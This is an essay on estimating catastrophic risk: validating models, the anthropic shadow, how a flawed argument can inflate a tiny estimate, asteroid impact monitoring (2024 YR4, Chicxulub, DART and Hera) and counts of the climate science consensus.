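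A model should also reproduce the past. This test is weaker than it sounds, because modellers usually calibrate a model first, adjusting its uncertain values until the output matches the record. With enough values to adjust, they can match the record for the wrong reasons. Oreskes and colleagues observe that new data usually force further adjustments, which suggests that the earlier match came more from tuning than from understanding the system. Small errors that hardly affect a match over twenty years can also grow large over a thousand.

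Out-of-sample prediction is a harder test to pass because the modeller can't tune the model to the answers. Some hydrologists divide their data in two, calibrate the model on the first part and test it on the second. Oreskes and colleagues say that the model usually fails and the modellers adjust it again, which turns the second part into calibration data too. Publishing a prediction and waiting is safer, and enough time has passed for climate scientists to check early projections of warming this way. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five cases in which researchers compared the predictions of groundwater models with what had happened, and none of the models had been accurate. Typically, the modellers had either misunderstood the system or failed to foresee a change in outside conditions. Even a model that passes may fail later if conditions move beyond those in which it succeeded.

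For some dangers, researchers can study an analogue, a similar process that occurs in nature. Before particle colliders opened, some people feared that collisions might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, had been striking the Moon for billions of years, often with more energy than any collider, without destroying it. But an analogue can differ from the real case in a feature that matters. Debris from a cosmic ray hitting the Moon would be moving fast, while a head-on collision between two beams could leave slow debris, which is more likely to react with ordinary matter. Physicists had to rework the argument using collisions between cosmic rays in open space.

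A model of a catastrophe can be tested against smaller events of the same kind, which can provide far more data. Ord and colleagues recommend checking whether a model of a huge disaster also gives the right frequency for lesser ones. Asteroid researchers rely on this approach when they extrapolate from the record of small impacts to large ones. The method can fail if large events involve a different mechanism. For example, an earth dam may hold through a hundred floods and then wash away in the first one that flows over the top, and the earlier floods would have given little warning.

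Researchers who run an experiment don't have to wait for a suitable event, and they can choose what to change. In 2022, NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into a small asteroid to see how far the asteroid's orbit would shift. But an experiment only shows what happens at the scale and in the conditions tested, and researchers can test only conditions they think are safe. They can be wrong about that, as they were in the Castle Bravo nuclear test, which exposed the error in the model by causing the harm.

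### What a clean record proves

It is tempting to treat a long period without a catastrophe as proof that the danger is small. Suppose a catastrophe has the same probability, p, every year, and each year is independent of the others. The chance of n years without one is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out an annual risk of 1% with 95% confidence, n must be large enough that a risk of 1% would produce such a lucky run no more than 5% of the time:

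0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

It therefore takes 299 event-free years. For small risks, the answer is roughly 3 divided by the annual risk.

| Annual risk to rule out | Event-free years needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Even a 1% annual risk adds up to a 63% chance of catastrophe over a century. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but at 95% confidence those 81 years rule out only annual risks above about 3.6%. Four years without a catastrophe from a new technology would rule out only annual risks above 53%. The confidence level means that a risk above the limit would produce such a record by luck less than 5% of the time, which is different from a 95% probability that the risk is below the limit. Calculating that probability requires combining the record with a starting estimate, using Bayes's theorem.

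Humanity has a much longer record with natural dangers, having survived them for at least 200,000 years. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) use this record to estimate limits on the annual risk of extinction from natural causes. If the risk were 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so they treat any higher risk as almost impossible. They think the risk is probably below 1 in 87,000, a level that would give humanity about a 10% chance of surviving that long. These limits cover asteroids, volcanoes and natural dangers nobody has thought of yet. They don't cover dangers that earlier people never faced, such as human-caused climate change or engineered diseases, because the years before a danger existed are not evidence that it is small.

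### Observer selection

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that deadly natural disasters look rarer than they are because only survivors can examine the historical record. Their simplest example is a volcanic eruption that has a 50% chance of occurring in a given period and leaves humanity a 10% chance of survival. Out of 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 would have an eruption, and people would survive on 50 of those. People would also survive on the 500 planets without an eruption, so only 50 of the 550 inhabited planets, or 1 in 11, would have an eruption in their past. The true chance of an eruption was 1 in 2, which is 5.5 times as high.

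The gap grows as the disaster becomes deadlier. If nobody could survive an eruption, no inhabited planet would have one in its past, however common such eruptions were. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the past should give people no confidence about events that would certainly kill everyone. They also criticise the cosmic-ray argument that colliders are safe, because nobody could have observed the Earth's destruction. The problem is smaller when the evidence comes from beyond Earth. Astronomers can count asteroids and watch for exploding stars in other galaxies, and what they find doesn't depend on what happened to life here.

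Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that the historical record needs no such correction. The 1-in-11 figure is what survivors would usually see if the true chance were 1 in 2. But survivors don't know the true chance, and their long survival is itself evidence that it is low.

Suppose, as in the example, that people look back over eleven periods and find one eruption, and the chance per period is either 1 in 11 or 1 in 2. Humanity would have a 39% chance of surviving all eleven periods if the chance is 1 in 11, but only a 0.14% chance if it is 1 in 2. Survival therefore favours the lower figure by a factor of about 281. Among planets that survive, a record of exactly one eruption is about 3.9 times as likely if the chance is 1 in 2, which favours the higher figure. Overall, the evidence favours 1 in 11 by a factor of about 72. The result is the same for a coin that lands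 heads once in eleven tosses, where the outcome has no effect on survival. Anyone who corrects for observer selection but ignores the evidence from survival counts only the factor of 3.9, and so favours the higher figure.

Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth's record and would have existed whatever happened here. The Martian could clearly take humanity's survival as evidence that eruptions are rare. Thomas argues that a human with the same information should reach the same conclusion, even though the human could not have observed humanity's extinction.

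The main question is whether people may count their own survival as evidence or must take it for granted. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues took it partly for granted by assuming that a species needs time to develop science before it can study its past. In their simplest version, this raised their limits on the risk by less than a factor of two. The increase was small because, if extinction were very likely each year, the few species that developed science would mostly have done so early and would have a short past. If science instead always took a fixed time to develop, and that time were close to 200,000 years, humanity's survival would provide almost no evidence about the risk, though Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider such a fixed schedule implausible. Thomas thinks the limits need no correction even in that case, because humanity's survival for long enough to develop science is also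 evidence.

The dispute continues, and *A Pin and a Balloon*, a paper on runaway global warming, defends the original argument against three objections. Thomas has the better case because it uses all the evidence survivors have. If he is right, a long record is as informative about deadly natural disasters as the arithmetic suggests.

### The chance that the model is wrong

When a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, it gives the risk on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Ord and colleagues show how to allow for the possibility that it isn't. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. The catastrophe must happen either with A true or with A false, so

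P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. This gives

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and the risk is 1 in 10,000 if it is. The case where the argument is sound adds 0.000000001 × 0.999, or almost exactly one in a billion, to the total risk. The case where it is flawed adds 0.0001 × 0.001, or 100 in a billion. The total is about 101 in a billion, roughly 100 times the report's figure, and 99% of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

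A much lower figure from the report would barely reduce the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a collider disaster. If the report's figure were that low and the other values stayed the same, the total would fall by only 1%.

Ord and colleagues think a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is optimistic for many arguments. Journals retract about 6 in every 100,000 biomedical papers, but by one estimate they would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers also escape retraction. A safety report on a collider probably gets more scrutiny than an ordinary medical paper, so these rates are only a rough guide.

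An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age failed in its theory. He calculated from the Earth's heat that it was between 20 and 40 million years old, which is far too young, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity produces additional heat. At Castle Bravo the theory was adequate but the model left something out, and the Mars spacecraft was lost to an error in the calculations. Long arguments offer many opportunities for error. One safety analysis for a collider at Brookhaven in New York State took about 30 steps to conclude that the risk from strange matter was below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk.

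One objection is that uncertainty about an argument could just as well mean that the risk is lower than the report's estimate. Ord and colleagues reply that one in a billion is already so close to zero that correcting nearly any mistake that matters will raise the estimate. The same reasoning lowers very high estimates. If an argument puts the chance of extinction from AI at 90%, but the argument has only a 50% chance of being sound and the risk would otherwise be 5%, the overall risk is 47.5%.

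The formula doesn't forbid every action, even though nobody can prove that something as trivial as dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Without any plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out.

P(X given not A), the risk if the argument is flawed, is harder to estimate. In the example above, raising it from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 would raise the total to about 1 in 10,000. Lowering it to one in a billion would bring the total back to the report's own figure. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what this value should be for a collider. A failed proof of safety doesn't make a disaster likely, and the risk then depends on the other evidence. The formula can therefore be used to show that a tiny estimate is less secure than it looks, but not to calculate a reliable replacement.

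Adding independent arguments can reduce the chance that all of them are wrong. A 2008 study co-written by Mangano gave three reasons not to fear that the Large Hadron Collider would make a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Any such black hole should evaporate at once. If it didn't, it should keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made similar black holes that stopped inside the Earth without destroying it. If stable black holes could lose their charge, either they would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or similar ones would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing and the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing would be one in a billion. But the arguments share some of their physics, so a single mistake could undermine more than one of them,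 and the real chance is probably higher.

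## Why do astronomers agree about asteroid impacts?

Astronomers can test a forecast of an asteroid's path within days by pointing a telescope at where the asteroid should be. Nearly all of these tests involve asteroids that will never hit anything, but the same equations apply to the ones that will. Astronomers can therefore build up a long record of an orbit model's successes and failures without a catastrophe.

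Astronomers agree about the risk of extinction from an impact because they can calculate asteroids' orbits accurately, have evidence that an impact has caused a mass extinction before, and can estimate from surveys how many large asteroids remain undiscovered. They know much less about how many people a given impact would kill.

### How an impact probability is calculated

Roa, Farnocchia and Chesley (2021), in *A novel approach to asteroid impact monitoring and hazard assessment*, describe how NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California calculates the chance that a particular asteroid will hit the Earth. The calculation starts with a list of observations, each giving the asteroid's position against the background stars at a known time. A computer begins with a rough guess at the orbit, works out where the asteroid should have appeared each time, and compares the results with the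 observations. It then adjusts the orbit until this sum is as small as possible:

Q = Σ (observed position − predicted position)² / σ²

Here σ is the typical error of each observation, so a sharp image counts for more than a blurred one. The orbit with the smallest Q is the best fit.

Because every observation contains some error, many slightly different orbits fit the observations almost as well as the best one. Together they form an error region around the best fit, and orbits near the middle are more probable than those at the edge. The software draws 10,000 orbits at random from this region, treats each as a "virtual asteroid", and computes their paths over 100 years. It records each time one comes within about 15 million km of the Earth.

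The simplest way to estimate the probability of an impact is to count the share of virtual asteroids that hit the Earth. *Non-gravitational Perturbations and Virtual Impactors* (2014) describes such a count for the asteroid 2009 FD, using a million virtual asteroids and including all impacts before 2200. Counting works badly for small probabilities. If the true chance is one in a million, a sample of 10,000 virtual asteroids will almost always contain no impacts. Roa and colleagues instead use software to search for orbits that fit the observations and hit the Earth, and then estimate how probable those orbits are. They calculate that the search would find 99% of possible impacts with a probability of 3 in 10 million.

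A small error in an asteroid's estimated speed adds up over the years, so by the date of a close approach its possible positions usually form a long, thin corridor. In a simplified case where the Earth lies in the corridor and the asteroid is equally likely to be anywhere along it, the chance of an impact is the Earth's width, about 12,700 km, divided by the corridor's length.

| Length of the corridor | Is the Earth inside it? | Chance of impact |
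|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 km | Yes | 1.3% |
| 400,000 km | Yes | 3.2% |
| 100,000 km | No | 0% |

New observations shorten the corridor. While the Earth remains inside, it fills a growing share of the corridor and the probability of impact rises, even though the asteroid's path has not changed. Once the corridor no longer reaches the Earth, the probability drops to zero. If the Earth had still been inside the 100,000 km corridor, the probability would have been 12.7%, and further observations might have raised it to 100%.

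It is therefore normal for an asteroid's estimated impact probability to rise and then fall sharply. If an estimate of 3.2% is right, about 32 of every 1,000 asteroids with that estimate will hit Earth and the rest will miss. If most of them did hit, the estimates would be too low.

A few impacts have also tested the method. In October 2008, astronomers in Arizona found 2008 TC3, an asteroid about 4 metres wide, about 20 hours before it reached the Earth. They calculated that it would hit northern Sudan. It exploded over the desert there, and searchers later collected pieces of it. Astronomers have since predicted several other impacts by small asteroids, but only hours ahead.

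### The case of 2024 YR4

An automated telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after it passed the Earth. Three centres monitor such objects: JPL, a European Space Agency (ESA) centre in Italy, and NEODyS, an Italian service. They soon found a small chance that it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. Their estimates of that chance rose for more than seven weeks, then fell sharply in less than a week.

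| Date | Chance of hitting the Earth | Chance of hitting the Moon |
|---|---|---|
| Late December 2024 | about 0.05% | – |
| 29 January 2025 | 1.3% | – |
| 18 February 2025 | 3.1% | – |
| 19 February 2025 | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| 20 February 2025 | 0.28% | 1% |
| 24 February 2025 | 0.004% | 1.7% |
| After observations in May 2025 | Excluded | 4% |
| After observations in February 2026 | Excluded | Excluded |

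The first two rows come from *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a chronology written at NASA. The figures for February 2025 come from NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025). The European estimate peaked slightly lower, at 2.8%, and had fallen to 0.001% by 25 February, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025).

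The specialists had expected this pattern. On 4 February, two weeks before the peak, Davide Farnocchia of JPL showed other agencies how the impact probability might change as new observations came in. His slides, *Potential impactor 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2025), include simulations in which it rose above 20%, but he thought it would probably fall below 0.1%. He could not rule out that the asteroid would fade from view before that happened, leaving a substantial risk that nobody could resolve until it came back in 2028.

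The estimates for the Moon illustrate the calculation. De Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026), in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, express the asteroid's future position as a distance along a line in a plane through the Earth. The best estimate from observations up to May 2025 was 269,000 km from the Earth, with a standard error of 23,000 km. The asteroid would hit the Moon if the true value lay between 257,870 and 260,500 km. If the errors follow a bell curve, the probability of impact was about 4%.

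In February 2026, when the asteroid was far too faint for any telescope on the ground, de Wit and colleagues observed it twice with the James Webb Space Telescope. The new estimate was 280,610 km, with a standard error of 720 km, so the band that leads to the Moon was about 28 standard errors away. The asteroid should pass about 22,900 km from the Moon's centre.

The same observations also tested the earlier orbit, which astronomers had calculated without them. Astronomers had predicted from that orbit where the asteroid would appear after eight months without a sighting, and de Wit and colleagues found the asteroid half a standard error from the predicted position. Three groups within the team also measured the images by different methods and got consistent positions.

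The team also checked how much a force missing from their model could matter. Sunlight warms an asteroid, and the heat its surface gives off pushes it very slightly, which is called the Yarkovsky effect. Allowing for this would increase the uncertainty about the 2032 encounter by only 5%. The team could therefore put a limit on how much their model left out, while researchers in many subjects can only guess.

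### How independent were the three centres?

The agreement between the three monitoring centres is weaker evidence than it looks. Borzych reports that on about 21 January 2025, JPL put the chance of an Earth impact at 0.5%, ESA's centre at 0.99% and NEODyS at 0.89%. The centres used largely the same observations, but weighted them differently and rejected different ones as unreliable.

Specialists from the centres met over the next two days to find the source of the differences. According to Farnocchia, they agreed that small differences were acceptable but that all three should cross 1%, the level at which an international network has to issue an official warning, at the same time. All three crossed it on 27 January, and the timing was partly the result of this agreement. In Goldman's terms, the second and third centres gave an outsider some further evidence, but much less than if they had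 collected their own data and never spoken.

The comparison helped catch mistakes. One astronomer had suggested that an image from 2018 showed the asteroid, which would have extended the known orbit by years. The specialists rejected the suggestion because the asteroid would have been too faint for that telescope to detect. Faggioli, Fenucci and colleagues (2025), who include staff from all three centres, say in *Coordinated Planetary Defence in action* that the centres' results aligned closely despite differences in method. At the peak in February, their estimates of the impact probability still ranged from 2.3% to 3.1%.

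The later observations are better evidence that the method works, because no meeting could influence where the asteroid would appear. Those observations, made with large telescopes, also settled the disagreement between the 2.3% and 3.1% estimates within a week.

The asteroid Apophis caused a similar alarm in December 2004. It is more than 300 metres wide, and its chance of hitting the Earth in 2029 briefly reached 2.7%. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) describes how astronomers found Apophis in archived images taken three months before its discovery. With this longer record of its path, they ruled out the 2029 impact within days. For 2024 YR4, the earliest usable image was taken no more than two days before the discovery, so astronomers had to wait for new observations, which a full Moon interrupted for about a week in February.

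Neither asteroid could have caused human extinction. Astronomers estimate that 2024 YR4 is about 60 metres wide, large enough to devastate a city, while the asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs was roughly 10 km wide.

### The impact 66 million years ago

About three-quarters of all species died out at the end of the Cretaceous period, 66 million years ago, including every dinosaur except the birds. Before 1980, most geologists looked for slow causes such as changes in climate or sea level. Then the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter, a geologist, and the chemists Frank Asaro and Helen Michel argued in *Science* that an asteroid was the cause. They had found that a thin layer of clay from the time of the extinction contained about 30 times the usual amount of iridium in Italy and about 160 times in Denmark. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust but more common in asteroids. They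 estimated from the amount in the clay that the asteroid was about 10 km wide, and proposed that dust from the impact had blocked the sunlight that plants need.

Many palaeontologists were unconvinced. Fossils of dinosaurs and other groups seemed to become scarcer well below the clay, as if these animals had died out gradually. In 1982 Philip Signor and Jere Lipps showed that a sudden extinction could leave the same pattern. If a species leaves one findable fossil every 100,000 years on average, its last known fossil will typically be about 100,000 years older than its extinction. Rare species therefore seem to disappear early, even if they all died out in the same year. Other critics argued that volcanoes could have produced the iridium, and asked where the crater was.

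Critics could test the impact hypothesis. An asteroid that large should have spread debris around the world and left a crater up to 200 km wide. Researchers found the iridium layer at many other sites, on land and under the sea. In 1984 they reported that quartz grains from the layer had microscopic fractures of a kind that forms under the extreme pressure of an impact.

In 1981, Glen Penfield and Antonio Camargo, two geophysicists looking for oil, described a huge circular structure buried under Mexico's Yucatán peninsula, but few people studying the extinction noticed. Ten years later they joined Alan Hildebrand and others in identifying it as an impact crater about 180 km wide, named Chicxulub after a nearby town. Its age matches that of the extinction, and the debris layer is thicker nearer the crater.

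In 2010 Peter Schulte and 40 co-authors reviewed the evidence in *Science* and concluded that the Chicxulub impact had triggered the mass extinction. Their agreement doesn't show how many other experts agreed, and several groups of scientists wrote to the journal to object. But the case met Miller's condition of varied evidence unusually well, since it drew on chemistry, mineralogy, fossils, dating and surveys of the crater.

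The main remaining argument is about the Deccan Traps, vast lava fields in western India. The eruptions that formed them began before the impact and continued after it, lasting several hundred thousand years in all, and released gases that could have changed the climate. The palaeontologist Gerta Keller has long argued that these eruptions were the main cause of the extinction, and that the Chicxulub impact came too early to have caused it. In 2019 two teams dated the lava by different methods. One found a large burst of eruptions shortly before the impact, while the other concluded that most of the lava came out afterwards. A 2020 study of ocean temperatures led by Pincelli Hull found that the main volcanic warming had ended before the extinction, which favours the impact as the cause.

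Scientists could still conclude that volcanism made the extinction worse or slowed the recovery, which would change how much of the damage they attribute to the asteroid. But hardly anyone disputes that a huge asteroid hit the Earth at about that time. The claim that impacts of this size happen and can do worldwide harm is therefore more secure than any single account of the extinction.

### Impact rates and sky surveys

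Willis and colleagues put the average interval between impacts at 100,000 years for asteroids 300 metres wide and 10 million years for those 3 km wide, a hundredfold increase. If the trend continues, asteroids 10 km wide hit about once every 110 million years, or roughly a 1 in 1 million chance per century. One impact on the scale of Chicxulub in the past 66 million years is consistent with that rate, though a single event is too little evidence to confirm it precisely.

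These are averages over a very long time. Astronomers can make better predictions for the next century by finding the asteroids and calculating their paths. In 1998 NASA set out to find at least 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than 1 km wide, and reached that goal by about 2011. The figure is now around 95%, and none of those found is known to be on course to hit the Earth in the next century. Surveys of smaller asteroids are much less complete. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of those more than 140 metres wide by 2020, but by 2025 astronomers had found fewer than half of an estimated 25,000.

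Astronomers can estimate how many asteroids they have not yet found. If a telescope sweeps the sky without using the existing catalogue, and 95 of the 100 large asteroids it detects are already listed, the catalogue is probably about 95% complete. Ecologists count fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking some and seeing how many of the next catch have marks. The estimate will be too optimistic if some asteroids have orbits that keep them hidden from every telescope, so astronomers adjust for how hard different orbits are to observe.

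If a survey has found 95% of the dangerous asteroids and none of those will hit the Earth, only the missing 5% pose a risk. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an impact by an asteroid between 1 and 10 km wide at about 1 in 6,000 in an average century, but only about 1 in 120,000 in the next century. For asteroids more than 10 km wide, the figures are about 1 in 1.5 million and less than 1 in 150 million. There are only a few such asteroids near the Earth, they are easy to see, and astronomers are confident that they have found nearly all of them.

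These estimates can still change, but mostly in ways that astronomers can foresee. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile and NASA's NEO Surveyor, a space telescope due for launch no earlier than September 2027, should find about ten times as many near-Earth objects as current telescopes, according to Borzych. These discoveries will probably lead to more alarms like the one over 2024 YR4, even though the Earth will be in no more danger than before.

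### DART and Hera

Astronomers also have some evidence about deflecting asteroids. On 26 September 2022, NASA's DART spacecraft deliberately hit Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres wide that orbits a larger asteroid, Didymos. Neither threatened the Earth. Dimorphos originally took 11 hours and 55 minutes to orbit Didymos, and NASA chose a pair because telescopes could measure a small change in that time.

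NASA had set a 73-second change in Dimorphos's orbital period as the minimum for success. The expected change was about 7 minutes if the spacecraft pushed Dimorphos without throwing up any debris. The measured change, 33 minutes, was larger because material thrown backwards from the surface gave Dimorphos an extra push, as exhaust gas does to a rocket.

Engineers describe the extra push with a momentum factor, β. If the spacecraft has mass m and speed v, and the asteroid has mass M and changes speed by Δv, then, leaving aside the angle of the collision,

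M × Δv = β × m × v.

A β of 1 means that the debris added nothing to the push. Andrew Cheng and colleagues (2023) estimated DART's β at about 3.6 if Dimorphos was as dense as its companion, but it could have been anywhere from 2.2 to 4.9 because nobody had measured Dimorphos's mass. The impact changed the asteroid's speed by only about 2.7 millimetres per second (Cheng et al., 2023; Lea, 2026, *Hera probe gets 1st good look at asteroid system*). If Dimorphos is heavier than Cheng and colleagues assumed, the same change in speed means a larger β.

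Hera, an ESA spacecraft that reached the two asteroids in November 2026, has measuring the mass as one of its tasks. Its team presented the first findings on 25 November, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *ESA's Hera spacecraft captures images of asteroid impact crater*, and planned to study the asteroids for six months. *В 2022 году человечество протаранило астероид*, a report by the Ukrainian news outlet 24 Канал, says that DART left a stadium-sized crater across the whole width of Dimorphos. The crater's size surprised researchers, since models made in 2024 had left open the possibility that there was no distinct crater. Dimorphos also tumbles chaotically, and hundreds of boulders surround the pair, though researchers have yet to confirm that they came from the collision.

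Some of the debris probably pushed Dimorphos sideways. A small companion craft photographed the collision, and researchers tracked 104 boulders in its images. Luinstra (2025), in *Hera observes asteroids as DART reveals more about its destination*, explains that most of them belonged to one group, which may have come from a rock struck by DART's solar panels. Hera should be able to check whether the push tilted Dimorphos's orbit. If such details matter, engineers can't assume that another asteroid would respond in the same way.

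DART showed that people can change an asteroid's path, but the method works only with early warning and for fairly small asteroids. Changing an asteroid's speed along its orbit round the Sun by 2.7 millimetres per second would move it by roughly 2,600 km over ten years, because a slight change in speed also changes how long each orbit takes. A single spacecraft like DART would have to hit an asteroid like Dimorphos about 25 years in advance to move it by the Earth's radius.

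An asteroid 10 km wide has about 240,000 times the mass of Dimorphos, so the collision that moved Dimorphos would shift it by only about 100 metres in a century. Deflecting it would probably require nuclear explosives, which nobody has tested on an asteroid. The risk of an extinction-level impact is therefore low almost entirely because such asteroids are rare and astronomers have looked for them.

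### What astronomers still don't know

Long-period comets are the main gap in the surveys. They spend most of their time far beyond the planets, where telescopes can't see them, and some return only once in hundreds of thousands of years. In January 2013, an astronomer in Australia discovered a comet that passed within about 140,000 km of Mars in October 2014. If it had been heading for Earth, people would have had less than two years to respond.

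Comets probably account for only a small share of impacts, but estimates of that share differ. The share matters most for very large objects, because surveys have removed so much of the uncertainty about asteroids. If 10 km comets hit Earth even 1% as often as 10 km asteroids do in an average century, the risk from them would about equal Ord's upper limit for asteroids of that size in the next century.

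But astronomers are unsure how often small asteroids hit the Earth and how much damage they do. Farnocchia puts the average interval between impacts by objects the size of 2024 YR4 at about 5,000 years. A line drawn between Willis and colleagues' figures for 30 and 300 metres gives about 800 years for an object 60 metres wide, or about six times as often. Few objects of this size have hit the Earth since people began to keep careful records, so it is hard to tell from actual impacts which estimate is closer.

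The damage an asteroid does depends on its mass, speed, strength and angle, and on what lies below. In 2013 an asteroid about 20 metres wide exploded high over Chelyabinsk in Russia, injuring more than 1,500 people and damaging more than 7,200 buildings. When astronomers first warned about the asteroid 2024 YR4, they thought it was between 40 and 90 metres wide. At the same density and speed, a 90-metre asteroid would have about eleven times the energy of a 40-metre one. Astronomers later used the James Webb telescope to narrow the range to between 53 and 67 metres. These differences affect whether a city should prepare to evacuate, but not the chance of extinction.

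The hardest question about an extinction-level impact is how large an asteroid would have to be to kill everyone. Willis and colleagues expect global devastation from an object 3 km wide. The Chicxulub asteroid was about 10 km wide, and hardly any land animals heavier than about 25 kg survived its impact, which is an alarming precedent for people, who weigh more than that. Recent simulations suggest that darkness after the impact stopped plants from growing for a year or more, while the world's food stores today would feed everyone for only some months.

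Unlike dinosaurs, humans can store food, burn fuel and grow crops under lamps, which might help some of them survive a large impact. An impact that killed 99.9999% of humanity would leave about 8,000 people, more than the 5,000 that some researchers use as the threshold for extinction. Astronomers have no special expertise in whether those survivors could find one another and raise children in a ruined climate, because that depends on farming, disease and social collapse.

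## What do climate scientists agree on, and where does the agreement stop?

Climate scientists agree that the Earth is warming and that people are the main cause, mostly because they burn coal, oil and gas. They also agree that further emissions will bring further warming, but their estimates of how much differ by about a factor of two. They disagree about how far warming has sped up in recent years and whether a major system of Atlantic currents could collapse. Few of them have studied whether climate change could kill everyone.

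### The evidence that people are the cause

Carbon dioxide (CO2) lets sunlight through but absorbs some of the heat the Earth gives off. Physicists measured this in the nineteenth century, and in 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that extra CO2 would warm the planet. The air contained about 280 parts per million (ppm) of CO2 before industrialisation and about 420 ppm by 2023.

Chemists can tell where the extra carbon came from. Plants contain a slightly smaller share of carbon-13, a heavy form of carbon, than the air does, and fossil fuels are the remains of plants. As CO2 has risen, the share of carbon-13 in the air has fallen. Oxygen has fallen too, as expected if the carbon came from burning something rather than from volcanoes.

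A brighter Sun would also warm the planet, but satellite measurements since 1978 show no lasting increase in the Sun's output. A brighter Sun should warm the atmosphere at every height, while extra CO2 should warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere, the layer that starts 10 to 15 km up. Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald calculated this in 1967, before measurements were good enough to check it. The stratosphere has since cooled, and ozone loss explains only part of the cooling. The oceans have gained heat too, so the air can't have warmed simply by drawing heat from them.

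The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses published climate research, combined these lines of evidence in 2021. It estimated that people had warmed the planet by about 1.07°C between the late nineteenth century and 2010–2019. The observed warming was 1.06°C, and the IPCC estimated that natural influences had contributed between −0.1°C and +0.1°C. The evidence has the variety that Miller looks for in a consensus. It comes from chemistry, satellites, weather balloons and ocean thermometers, so a single faulty instrument or assumption could not account for all of it.

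The IPCC became more confident as the evidence accumulated. By 1995 it had found strong evidence of a human influence on the climate, according to Oreskes in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change*. By 2021 it called that influence "unequivocal", as the psychologist John Cook notes in Monash Lens' *The scientific consensus on climate change gets even stronger*.

### How researchers counted the consensus

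Oreskes made the first well-known count in 2004. She checked 928 abstracts of scientific papers published between 1993 and 2003 against the IPCC's conclusion that greenhouse gases had probably caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years. She found that 75% explicitly or implicitly accepted it, 25% took no position and none disagreed. She originally reported searching for "climate change", but *Corrections and Clarifications* (2005), published in *Science*, corrected the reported search term to "global climate change", which is much narrower.

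In 2013 Cook and colleagues published a larger count, covering 11,944 abstracts from 1991 to 2011. Volunteers rated each abstract on a scale from explicit endorsement to explicit rejection, without seeing who had written it. In 2021 Lynas, Houlton and Perry used almost the same scale in *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change*, for a random sample of 3,000 papers from the 88,125 published since 2012. They removed 282 that were not about climate science.

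| Count | Abstracts | Endorse | No position or uncertain | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oreskes (2004) | 928 | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Cook and colleagues (2013) | 11,944 | 32.6% | 66.7% | 0.7% |
| Lynas and colleagues (2021) | 2,718 | 31% | 69% | 0.15% |

Oreskes found far more endorsements mainly because she assumed that anyone studying the effects of climate change, or ways to limit it, accepted that people cause it. When Cook's team rated abstracts from the same years by stricter rules, only 28% endorsed the claim and, as in Oreskes's study, none rejected it.

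The well-known 97% figure counts only abstracts that took a position on human-caused warming, 97.1% of which endorsed it. Lynas and colleagues got 99.53% by this method, but their headline figure of 99.85% counts every paper that doesn't object as part of the consensus. They argue that geologists rarely say they accept plate tectonics, and that researchers who doubted human-caused warming would be unlikely to publish many studies of its effects without mentioning their doubt.

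Critics answered that this assumes the consensus it is supposed to measure. They pointed out that counting only explicit and implied endorsements as support would give a figure of about 32% from the same data. They also suspected that sceptical authors tone down their abstracts to get past reviewers. To test this, they rated just the abstracts of 50 papers that they had read and judged sceptical, and found that 54% of them would have passed as neutral or as implied endorsements.

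That is a fair objection to the method, but it hardly changes the result. If 54% of sceptical papers don't show their scepticism in the abstract, the four that Lynas and colleagues found imply about nine in the whole sample, or 0.3%. Cook's team had better evidence about neutral papers, because they asked authors to rate their own work. Authors rated 2,142 papers and classed 39 as rejecting human-caused warming, where the volunteers had found only 12, so some sceptical papers do have neutral abstracts. But authors also classed more than half of the papers with neutral abstracts as endorsements, and among papers they rated as taking a position, 97.2% endorsed human-caused warming. Only 14% of the authors replied, which leaves some room for bias.

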